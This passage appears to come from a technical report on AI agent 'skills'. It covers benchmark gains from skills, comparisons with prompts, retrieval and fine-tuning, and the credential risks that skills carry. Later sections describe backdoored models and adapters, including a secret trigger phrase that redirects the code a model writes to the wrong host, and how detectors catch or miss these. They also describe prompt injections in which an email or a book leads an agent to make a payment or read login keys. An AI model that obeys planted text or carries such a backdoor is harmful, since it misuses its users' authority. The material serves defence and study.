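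Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested 19 models. The models passed 93% of single tasks and 74% of chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed. Success on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-task rates would predict. Part of the reason may be that few tasks in a chain depended on earlier ones. Successful runs typically needed only 14 calls for 20 tasks, so an agent could evidently skip some of the work. An agent can't skip any of the six steps in overdue-invoices, so the company would be unwise to count on the same advantage.

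Wan and colleagues also found that in 77% of the failed runs on those chains, the agent made all the right changes and went wrong only in delivering the final answer. The equivalent here would be sending seven correct emails and then reporting eight in the chat. A script can prevent this mistake by writing the summary directly from the saved progress file.

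## How much skills improve an agent's results

Researchers measure what a skill adds by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the skill. On SkillsBench, which covers eight fields, well-made skills raised the share of tasks that agents completed from about a third to about half. In another study, limited to software work, public skills made almost no difference on average. The researchers chose their tasks and skills very differently, which explains much of the gap between the results.

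### A third of the tasks, then half

The latest version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times with no skill and three times with curated skills, which people who knew the task had written or selected, for a total of 9,396 runs. A run passed only if its output met every check in a test script.

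The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are now a generation old.

Gains in points are hard to compare, because a model that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved:

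g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 46.8% to 66.5%. It gained 19.7 of a possible 53.2 points, so its normalized gain (g) was about 37%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more points (23.2), but it started from 26.9%, so its normalized gain was only about 32%. The mean over all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

A few tasks account for much of the improvement. The ten that benefited most gained 67 points on average, nearly half of the total, while the other 77 gained about 10 points each. In one of the ten, agents had to identify flood risks from river measurements. Without a skill, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard method of the US Geological Survey, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The agents had lacked one specific piece of knowledge, and the overdue-invoices skill supplies knowledge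 of this kind too.

The gains varied a lot by field:

| Field | Gain (points) | Pass rate without → with skills | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% → 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content | 24.1 | 23.3% → 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% → 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% → 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% → 33.3% | 9 |
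| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% → 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% → 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% → 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less about specialised scientific procedures in training than about programming, so skills help more with scientific tasks. That is plausible, but each field had five to 16 tasks, so a few unusual ones could change how the fields rank.

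Agents improved least on tasks with many skills or very long ones. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, detailed ones 14.5 and comprehensive documentation 0.7. The 0.7 figure comes from five tasks, which may be hard to help with for other reasons, so it doesn't prove that shortening a long skill would make it more effective.

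### Why 13 tasks got worse

Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs of the same task and found that some skills recommended an elaborate method when a simpler one would have worked. Others replaced a better approach that the model would have taken by default, or sent the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. These skills described a single correct procedure without giving its limits or a fallback.

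One of these tasks, on sequencing exam blocks, also appears in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026). The task allows several methods, but its skills favour integer programming, an exact mathematical technique. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills but timed out in all three with them, in one case after repeatedly debugging its integer program. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same skills, and in one run it abandoned the recommended method after having difficulty with it.

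The losses in SkillsBench were small. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of four runs. Some of the 13 tasks probably got worse by chance.

### Public skills for software work

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, built tasks around 98 public skills for software work, pairing each skill with a real code repository. A language model read each skill and wrote ten requirements that the skill should help with, along with tests for them. Agents attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it in each of four combinations of model and harness, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2.6, none of which was the strongest of its time.

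With skills, the average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In 69% of the pairs, the skill didn't change the test results. The researchers loaded the skill at the start of every assisted run, so this wasn't because agents overlooked the skills. The requirements also came from the skills, which should have worked in the skills' favour.

Some skills had large effects, even though the average was near zero. The most helpful skill, viper-configuration, raised the score by 17.7 points. It covers a library for reading a program's settings, and agents were expected to use that library to meet the requirements. They used it in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. The most harmful skill, asyncio-patterns, lowered the score by 17.0 points.

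A third skill, github-actions-templates, shows that relevant material can make results worse. One task required files in a folder named "ci", but the skill's template put them somewhere else. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template and failed 14 of 16 checks. It had passed all 16 without the skill. An agent could make a similar mistake with overdue-invoices if reminder-email.md contained a sample customer's name and amount instead of blanks.

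Han, Zhang and colleagues classed four skills as significantly helpful, two as significantly harmful and 92 as neither. Even if none of the 98 skills had an effect, the statistical threshold they used would class up to about five as significant, so some of the six results may be due to chance. The effects of viper-configuration and asyncio-patterns are probably real, because each was large and went in the same direction in all four combinations.

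### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The choice of tasks partly explains these results. SkillsBench reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, along with tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Its 16.6-point gain therefore applies to tasks where a skill matters, and the average gain over everything a user might ask is surely lower. The focus on software explains less, because skills raised scores by 11.6 points even on the software tasks in SkillsBench.

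The two benchmarks also score results differently. If a skill fixes the only failing check out of 16, the score rises from 0% to 100% on SkillsBench, but only from 94% to 100% on SWE-Skills-Bench.

The source of the skills also matters. Li and colleagues drew theirs from the top quarter by quality, with an average rating of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. For 23 SkillsBench tasks that came with a single skill, Cheng and colleagues searched 37,596 marketplace skills for alternatives. They tested three combinations of model and harness. On the same tasks and models, the skill ranked most relevant added 4.8 points on average, about half the 10.1 points added by the benchmark's own skill.

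A relevant skill can still leave out the hard part of a task. For a task on cleaning laboratory data, the top-ranked skill could convert medical units, but only if the agent already knew each value's unit, and working that out was part of the task. Cheng and colleagues then ranked the same candidates by how many of the required steps each one supported. Agents using the new top-ranked skills scored 4.35 to 5.80 points higher than agents using the old ones. That difference is only three or four runs out of 69 in each combination, and the researchers had developed the method on the same tasks, so the method still needs testing on new tasks.

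Finally, a skill helps little when the agent would take the right steps without it. In SWE-Skills-Bench, a skill for the testing tool Vitest raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41.3 points, mostly because it led the agent to install the tool and run the tests. In the other three combinations of model and agent, the agent nearly always did this anyway, and the skill had no consistent effect.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found the same pattern in investment tasks. Skills raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding one model that failed every task. The largest gains came in calculations such as portfolio optimisation. Agents without skills already scored 0.681 at extracting standard figures from company filings, and the skill made no difference there. The skills came with finance tools that the agents without skills lacked, so part of the gain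 comes from those tools. The models in the main experiment ranged from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) offers a related explanation, which is that skills matter less when the environment gives detailed feedback, because an agent that sees an informative error message can often correct itself. This could apply to software work, where tests and compilers report mistakes immediately. But the evidence is thin. The study found a gain of 8.9 points over 180 runs of a cybersecurity agent, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6. That range includes both zero and the 18.9 points that SkillsBench found for cybersecurity, so the result is consistent with either no benefit or a large one.

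### How much depends on the model and harness

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues also ran all 87 SkillsBench tasks in nine combinations of three models and three harnesses, three times with skills and three times without. Skills improved the overall pass rate in every combination, by 4.60 to 19.54 points:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% → 54% | 31% → 48% | 24% → 44% |
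| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% → 44% | 36% → 50% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2% → 7% | 3% → 17% | 13% → 25% |

The harness can matter as much as the skills. GPT-5.5 gained the most from skills in OpenCode, but even with them it did barely better there than in Codex without them. Some of each gain may also come from an instruction to consult the skills, which agents without skills didn't receive.

On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped in some combinations and hurt in others. The true number is probably lower, because each condition had only three runs and a single unlucky run could count as harm. The drop on the exam-block task, where DeepSeek went from three passes to none, is less likely to be due to luck.

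A model also has to be capable enough to follow a skill. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), which looked at combinations of task and skill known to respond to skills, skills added as much as 31.1 points for frontier and mid-level models but almost nothing for weak ones. The figure for frontier models is partly circular, because the researchers mostly selected combinations in which those models had benefited. Still, a skill can make up for some difference in ability. In SkillsBench, MiniMax M2.7 with skills (34.9%) did slightly better than the stronger GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%).

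When a task needs several skills, a plan for combining them helps. On the 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues wrote plans that listed what each step must produce and which later steps need it. Compared with a general instruction to use the skills, these plans raised the pass rate from 52.0% to 58.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 39.8% to 51.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one task, agents had to extract dates and totals from scanned receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 failed all three runs without a plan. With one, it saved the text from each receipt, went back to that text to correct mistakes, and passed all three.

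### Skills that models write for themselves

Writing skills takes time, so it would be convenient if agents could do it. Li and colleagues had one agent study a task and write skills for it, and then gave those skills to a fresh agent. The results were worse than with no skill at all:

| Harness and model | No skill | Skills written by the model | Curated skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
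| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some of the skills were simply wrong. In a task on calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the model-written skill asserted that the measurements were in millimetres. The second agent trusted it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The researchers later changed the test to accept that reading of the data, which shows that the units were open to dispute.)

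Bad content can't fully explain the drop of 8.1 to 11.5 points, however. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers audited, the second agent never opened the new skills, so their content couldn't have affected the result. In Claude Code, the two agents worked one after the other in the same trial, and writing the skill sometimes used up the time for doing the task. The drop therefore reflects the whole procedure and is a poor measure of the skills' quality.

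FinSkillBench found that skills agents wrote for themselves had roughly no effect on results. They changed the mean score by 0.005, although agents loaded them in 97.7% of runs. The median run also used twice as many tokens. This makes sense because a model that writes down what it already knows gains no new information.

### Skills that improve through testing

An agent can learn something new by trying a skill, seeing where the skill fails and revising it. *SkillEvolver* (2026) did this on 83 SkillsBench tasks and reached a pass rate of 56.9%, compared with 43.6% for human-curated skills and 29.9% without a skill. It beat the human-curated skill on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and lost on 21.

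Tao, Wu and colleagues took the idea further in *Skill∞* (Skill-infinity, October 2026). Their optimising agent starts with a generic skill and uses the record of a run to find out what went wrong. It then writes one or two revised versions, tests them and sends them to a separate reviewer, which rejects changes that make no real difference. The agent can try up to four versions per skill. The model's weights stay the same.

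In one task, agents had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and they failed every trial with the generic skill. The optimising agent found that the individual parts were correct but the combined files put some of them in the wrong place. It added a script that positioned the parts correctly, and agents passed all five trials with the new skill.

The optimiser's own instructions are also a skill, and the same procedure can improve them. For example, the agent noticed that it had been accepting revisions that scored no better than the original. It added a rule to accept such a revision only if the record showed progress on the problem it was meant to fix.

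Tao and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-6 Luna in Codex. The pass rate was 45.5% with no skill, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with Skill∞. Skill∞ reached 55.9% without the step in which the optimiser improves its own instructions. SkillEvolver reached 54.5%, so it didn't repeat its earlier lead over human-curated skills. Skill∞ also beat human-curated skills with GPT-5.6 Luna and in OpenCode.

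Skill∞'s 4.3-point lead over human-curated skills depends heavily on five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% and human-curated skills scored 40%. Without those tasks, the lead would be about 1.2 points. Human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. In office work, both scored 70.0%, barely above the 68.6% scored with no skill.

The comparison also gives the optimiser an advantage. It could read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks, and it tuned each skill for a particular benchmark task, while SkillsBench required human authors to write for a whole class of problems. A company could still use this approach if it can supply reliable tests. For overdue-invoices, it would need past invoices for which someone has already worked out who should get a reminder. An optimisation took about 8.7 million input tokens on average, so the approach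 would suit a skill the company uses often.

### What the comparisons leave out

A skill adds text to the context window, and even irrelevant text might affect an agent's results. Researchers could check this by giving the agent irrelevant text of the same length as the skill, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench lacks this control. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) reports a similar test on logic and mathematics problems. Rewording or renaming a skill left its effect largely unchanged, but replacing its instructions while keeping its name eliminated the largest gains. The content of the instructions therefore matters, at least for problems like these.

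Another difficulty is that agents don't get the same result every time. When *EvoSkill v2* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task in a banking benchmark, they had both passes and failures on 16% to 53% of the tasks. Yet 37 of the 45 skill optimisers in its survey score each task only once. A company that tests overdue-invoices on a handful of examples could easily draw the wrong conclusion. To reliably detect an improvement in the pass rate from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 runs with the skill and 200 without.

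Most of these studies also give the agent the right skill. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this an upper bound, because an agent in ordinary use must find the skill in a library. Liu and colleagues found that agents often miss it. SkillBuffBench will compare agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill or a full library, using 11 models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026 it had four tasks and no results. The newest model in the completed studies is GPT-6 Luna, and human-curated skills raised its pass rate by 10.9 percentage points.

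## How skills differ from prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

A company that wants an agent to follow its reminder policy could write a skill, paste the policy into each request, put it in the agent's permanent instructions, let the agent search for it, or train a model on it. A skill is much closer to a prompt than to training, because the model receives it as text. Researchers have recently tried turning skills into model weights, which can save tokens, but people can then no longer read the rules the agent follows.

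### The same policy in five forms

If the clerk pastes the reminder policy into the chat on Monday, the agent can follow it for that conversation, but the clerk has to paste it again next week, perhaps from an old copy. Standing instructions remove that chore because the harness adds them to every conversation. But the agent then also reads the reminder policy when someone asks it to book a meeting room.

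With retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that best match the request. A search for "late payers" might return the handbook's paragraph on disputed bills but not the order of the six steps. *Anything2Skill* (2026) argues that retrieval mainly supplies fragments of fact, so the agent has to work out the procedure again each time. This isn't always true, since a company could put a complete checklist in the collection.

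The overdue-invoices folder keeps the procedure, the email template and the script together, and the agent opens them when a request matches the description. With fine-tuning, the company would train a model on past invoices paired with the right responses, so the model wouldn't need these instructions at run time. The agent would still have to look up this week's invoices, because they change after training ends.

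| | One-off prompt | Standing instructions | Retrieved documents | Skill | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location of the knowledge | One conversation | A file or setting | A searchable collection | A folder | The model's weights, or a file of extra weights |
| When it takes effect | When the user sends it | In every conversation | When a search finds the right passage | When the agent opens SKILL.md | Whenever the trained weights are running |
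| Cost per use | The full text and the user's effort | The full text, even for unrelated tasks | A search and the passages it finds | A short description always, the rest when needed | No instruction text, but someone must host the trained weights |
| Cost to change | Edit the next prompt | Edit the file | Edit the document and refresh the search index | Edit the folder and any copies | Prepare examples, train and test again |
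| Can a person read it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the scripts | Only the training examples |
| Can it carry code to run? | Only as text | Only as text | Only as text | Yes, as files | No |
| Does it move between models? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the harness has the right tools | Usually not |

A skill's text can be moved to another model but may not help it as much. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills raised the score of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, by 14.2 points on one group of tasks, but raised GPT 5.4's score by only 3.1.

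Skills and standing instructions can also overlap. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) put a whole set of skills in the system prompt because the rules applied to every coding task and came with no scripts. Loading a skill in stages saves money only if the agent leaves much of it unread. *Skill Blocks* (2026) found an advantage for large skills in long conversations, but almost none for short procedures that the agent always needed. An agent that only chased invoices might as well have the policy in its standing instructions.

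### A loaded skill is still text

Once the agent opens SKILL.md, the instructions are in the context window beside the clerk's request, and the model can overlook or misread them as it can any prompt. Han and colleagues scored how much of a skill's required procedure agents carried out. Even in runs where the agent had opened the right skill, the best combination of model and harness met only 64% of the requirements, weighted by importance. Putting the whole skill in the initial instructions made agents use it more often, but they followed it hardly any better. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases with skills.

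Following a skill halfway can be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues paired 779 runs that used a skill with runs of the same tasks without one. Skills helped only when the agent scored above about 0.5 out of 1 for following the procedure and avoiding forbidden actions. Below that, agents tended to commit to the skill's tool or format without finishing the job properly. For example, an agent using the overdue-invoices skill might run the script, skip the customer database and draft a reminder for a disputed bill, whereas an agent without the skill might have asked the clerk whom to contact.

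Unlike a prompt, a skill is packaged for reuse, selected by the agent and able to include scripts. A whole department can use one reviewed copy, and staff don't have to remember to paste it in. But only the scripts make part of the result independent of how the model interprets the text, so a rule that would have serious consequences if broken belongs in a script or in the harness.

### Turning a skill into an adapter

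Fine-tuning every weight in a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. The small matrices for all the adapted layers form an adapter, a separate file that a server can load onto the base model or remove.

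*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) trains one adapter for each skill. A language model first reads SKILL.md and writes requests that would call for the skill. For overdue-invoices, one might be "Which customers should hear from us this week?" A model then answers each request with SKILL.md in its context, describing the steps to take, the files to inspect and how to check the result. These pairs of requests and answers are synthetic demonstrations, so no person has to write them.

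The base model then learns to give the same answers without seeing SKILL.md. Training reduces this quantity, the loss:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ ; M + adapter)

Here xᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the t-th token of its answer, yᵢ,<ₜ is the part of the answer before that token, and M is the base model. The loss falls as the adapted model assigns a higher probability to each token of the demonstration. Training changes only the adapter's parameters.

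At run time, the system uses the skill's name to find the matching adapter and loads it onto the base model, so the body of SKILL.md stays out of the context window. An adapter is about 24 megabytes, over 3,000 times the size of the median skill folder, but the model doesn't read it as text. The method replaces only the written instructions, so list_overdue.py would still have to be on disk.

Zhang and Qi tested the method on 210 software tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, using Qwen3.6-27B. The model solved 65 tasks with the adapters, 59 with no skill and 54 with the full text of SKILL.md. It also used 6.6% fewer tokens per step with the adapters than with the full text, not counting the tokens needed to prepare the adapters.

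The differences in tasks solved are weak evidence. If the tasks are independent trials, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With n = 210, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points in both comparisons. The adapters led no skill by 2.9 points and the full text by 5.2 points, or 0.6 and 1.2 standard errors. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors. All three conditions used the same tasks, so it is fairer to compare them skill by skill. The published results for each skill give standard errors of about 4.0 and 3.3 points, which still puts the leads at only 0.7 and 1.6 standard errors. Zhang and Qi also report that the adapters matched or beat the full text on 18 of 21 skills, but ten of those were ties.

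Zhang and Qi chose the 21 skills by their results in the original benchmark. They took the seven that had raised pass rates and, from those that had made no difference to pass rates, the 14 with the largest increases and decreases in token use. Leaving out every skill that had lowered the pass rate should have favoured the full text, but the full text still came last. This may be because the skills affect Qwen differently from the models in the original tests, or it may be chance.

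Training on demonstrations of any software skill may teach general habits that help, so some of the benefit may have little to do with the particular skill. On a subset of the tasks, the model solved 46.7% with the correct adapter, 35.6% with the correct text, and 35.6% with an adapter for the least similar skill.

In a similar experiment, the text did better than the adapters. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, trained adapters for 41 skills from SkillsBench on answers that Qwen3-8B had given with the skill in its prompt. On 323 tasks, the mean score was 55.5% with no skill, 77.0% with the text and 68.0% with the better set of adapters. The adapters thus provided a little over half of the text's benefit. The researchers had written the tasks to require specific details from the skills, which favours the text, but companies often write skills to supply such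 details. Zhang and Qi acknowledge that an adapter may lose rare cases, and in overdue-invoices the disputed bill is a rare case that matters a great deal.

A company would also have to train a new adapter after every policy change. *Parametric Skills* (2026) and *LatentSkill* (2026) reduce that work by training a separate network that reads a skill and produces an adapter in a single pass. The company would still have to test each adapter, because nobody could check it by reading it.

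### Taking the text away during training

Another approach lets the model practise with the skill file before removing it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave a model skill files at the start of this training and withdrew them in stages. One test was ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating a potato and putting it in the fridge. There, the model could use six files in the first stage, at most three in the second and none in the third.

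Every ten training steps, Lu and colleagues compared the model's success with and without skills on tasks matched to each file, and kept only the files that still helped. The benefit of the skills grew while the model was learning to follow them, then shrank towards zero as it learned to do the tasks without them. When the model had all six files throughout training and lost them only for the final test, its success rate fell by 12.3 points. After gradual withdrawal, its success rate was 1.6 points higher without the files than with them.

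The 3-billion-parameter model trained with SKILL0 completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks with no skill text. AgentOCR, a comparable method that trains without skills, reached 78.2%. SkillRL, which keeps the skills as text, reached 82.4%, but that figure comes from a simplified version of the method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SKILL0 and SkillRL scored almost the same, at 89.8% and 89.9%.

The smaller SKILL0 model also used about 380 tokens per step, compared with 2,210 for SkillRL. Removing the skills accounts for only part of the difference. SKILL0 also compresses each task's history into an image, and AgentOCR, which does the same, used about 380 tokens too.

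A model that has absorbed old skills may have trouble with new ones. *Skill0.5* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats general and task-specific skills differently. General advice, such as how to search a room systematically, is trained into the model's weights. Instructions for a particular kind of task stay as text, so people can add or replace them.

The training method depends on how often the model succeeds at a task. If it fails all eight attempts, it tries again with the general skills in its context, and training teaches it to reproduce any successful attempts without them. Tasks of medium difficulty get ordinary reinforcement learning. On easy tasks, the system also runs the model without the task-specific instructions. If removing them makes little difference to success, training discourages the model's current behaviour, since the model has probably memorised the task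 instead of using the instructions.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three types of ALFWorld task and tested it on those and on three unfamiliar types, for which it received new written skills:

| Method | Treatment of skills after training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillRL | All skills stay as text | 90.8% | 45.3% |
| SKILL0 | Old skills in the weights, new ones as text | 85.1% | 39.6% |
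| Skill0.5 | General skills in the weights, task-specific ones as text | 93.1% | 58.5% |

The percentages for unfamiliar tasks are consistent with a test of 53 games, so Skill0.5 beat SkillRL by seven games, or about 1.4 standard errors. It also led on unfamiliar products in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but by only 3.9 points. The mixed approach looks promising, though these results don't yet show that it is better.

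In one failed run, the SKILL0 model had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp, with a new skill that instructed it to switch on the lamp as soon as it got there. The model referred to the skill in its reasoning, but then carried the bowl to a side table and repeatedly tried to pick up the lamp. It had practised moving objects around in training. A model trained on a one-week reminder policy could similarly keep sending reminders after one week, even when a new file in its context specifies two weeks.

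### Reading and removing what an agent has learned

If someone adds a line to reminder-policy.md that sends certain customers different bank details, a colleague can find and delete it, but a model's weights contain no readable text to check. Swadha and colleagues trained models to write out the skill that an adapter contained. When the adapters had been trained only on example answers, as in Skill-to-LoRA, these models recovered 1–2% of the instructions.

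*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a reviewer could detect hidden behaviour. Bulut fine-tuned a small model so that, when a prompt contained a secret phrase, the code it wrote would contact the wrong web host. A language model then reviewed a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. It flagged 40 of 47 tampered models when fine-tuning had changed all the weights of the main layers, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 48 models tampered with using LoRA adapters, but caught 41 of them when it instead saw a comparison of the original and adapted models' outputs on six sample tasks.

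Other detectors have done better on adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used weight statistics to separate all 50 clean test adapters from the 50 tampered ones for each of three models. But the detector was trained on adapters with the same two kinds of trigger as the test adapters, and the test included no attempts to evade it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that another weight-based detector missed every time. Even a perfect detector of this kind would warn of tampering but not reveal the rule that the model had learned.

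Running the model can reveal more. Swadha and colleagues trained two adapters to add a pointless step to each ALFWorld game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. An agent that could play the original and adapted models side by side identified the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions. Testing a model this way takes much longer than reading a policy file, and the tests might never trigger a rule that applies to one customer in a thousand.

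How easily a company can remove a skill depends on where the skill is stored. Deleting the overdue-invoices folder stops new sessions from loading the skill, but the company should also close any session that has already read the text. A separate adapter is also easy to unload. Training like SKILL0's, however, mixes the skill into the model's own weights, and the dependable way to remove it is to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

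A skill's instructions are readable text, which is a security advantage over fine-tuned weights, but only if someone reads them. Neither text nor weights limit what a credential permits. An agent whose token allows editing can alter an invoice whether it learned how from SKILL.md or from a fine-tuned adapter, and only narrower permissions can rule that out.

### When to use each method

A one-off prompt is enough for a job that nobody expects to repeat. Standing instructions suit short rules that apply to everything the agent does, such as never sending an email without approval. Retrieval is better for a large body of facts when each task needs only a few of them, such as the payment terms in hundreds of customer contracts. A skill is the best choice for a procedure that recurs, changes occasionally and needs scripts or templates.

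Fine-tuning makes sense when a task is frequent, stable and well covered by good examples the company already has. In another ALFWorld test by Swadha and colleagues, an adapter trained on 1,477 expert games won 81.3% of new games, while the best groups of written skills averaged about 67%. The adapter won every game that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object, which each follow a fixed sequence of steps. It lost every game that required two objects, while the written skills won 35–43% of those.

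The adapter also worked only with its own base model, so Llama-3.1-8B couldn't load it. But Llama could use a written skill that an agent had produced by watching the adapted model play, and this raised its success rate from 5% to 55%. Part of that gain came from fixing badly formatted commands, which almost any skill would have done.

For overdue-invoices, the written skill is the better option. If the weekly run takes 20 steps and the model rereads 1,200 tokens of instructions at each one, the skill uses about 1.25 million input tokens a year. That is too little to justify training and testing an adapter each time the accounts department changes the policy. An accountant can also correct the policy file without an engineer.

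The methods work well together if the company uses each for a different purpose. The agent could retrieve a customer's contract, follow the skill for the reminder and obey a standing instruction to wait for approval. Combining text with an adapter takes more care. In the ALFWorld test, a 148-word skill raised the adapter's success rate from 81.3% to 85.8%, but an 847-word skill lowered it to 71.6%, probably because the adapter had trained without any skill text in its prompt.

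A company should repeat its tests when it changes models, since a newer model may no longer need the skill. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Gain* that the skills a model could do without differed from one model to another. They also warn that a skill with no measurable benefit isn't always redundant, because the model may be failing both with and without it. The accounts department should therefore check that the new model handles late invoices correctly without the skill before deleting the folder.

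## What a skill can reach with the agent's credentials

A skill acts through the agent's session and has no account or password of its own, so it can reach any file, program or service the session can reach, however narrow its description. The description of the overdue-invoices skill mentions only late bills and reminders, but if the agent holds an administrator's token for the accounting service, a wrong line in SKILL.md could lead the agent to delete invoices.

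Installing a skill adds no new privileges. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving the skill authority to direct an agent that already has privileges. The operating system limits what the agent's process can do, the harness determines which tools the model has, and each outside service checks the credential. These controls normally don't depend on which skill prompted the action. Claude Code, for example, runs every skill through one general Skill tool, so a new skill doesn't get its own entry in the list of tools.

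### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is power a program has because of where it runs, not because anyone granted it for the task. When the agent starts list_overdue.py on the clerk's laptop, the script normally runs under the clerk's user account. The operating system checks whether the clerk may open a file, but it has no information about whether chasing invoices requires that file.

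Programs with this kind of authority can misuse it on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Norm Hardy, describes the classic case, which happened at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

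Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from both the user and its own licence, and it could not keep the two separate. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence. The remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

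An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because requests and data reach it as text in the same context window. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't mention that the user's task was read-only. The second agent then makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the credential but can't detect that the payment request came from an email.

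The misleading text can also come from the skill. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) points out that a malicious author doesn't need to break into anything, since the user has already delegated enough authority to the agent. A skill written in good faith can cause the same trouble by accident. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines a reading skill that sends excerpts of an e-book to a language model, gets back a small program for finding the chapters, and runs it. If someone hid instructions in the book, the program could read the user's login keys for other computers and the secrets that other skills keep in a shared folder, none of which the reading skill needs.

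### Sixteen permissions for a job that needs four

Suppose each of the four services in the invoice example lets an authorised program read records, write them (create or change them), delete them, and send or post messages. That makes 16 permissions, and overdue-invoices needs only four of them:

| Service | Read | Write | Delete | Send or post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting service | Needed | Could change the bank details on a bill | Could remove an unpaid invoice | Could send a bill to the wrong customer |
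| Customer database | Needed | Could replace a contact's address | Could erase a customer's record | Could message every customer |
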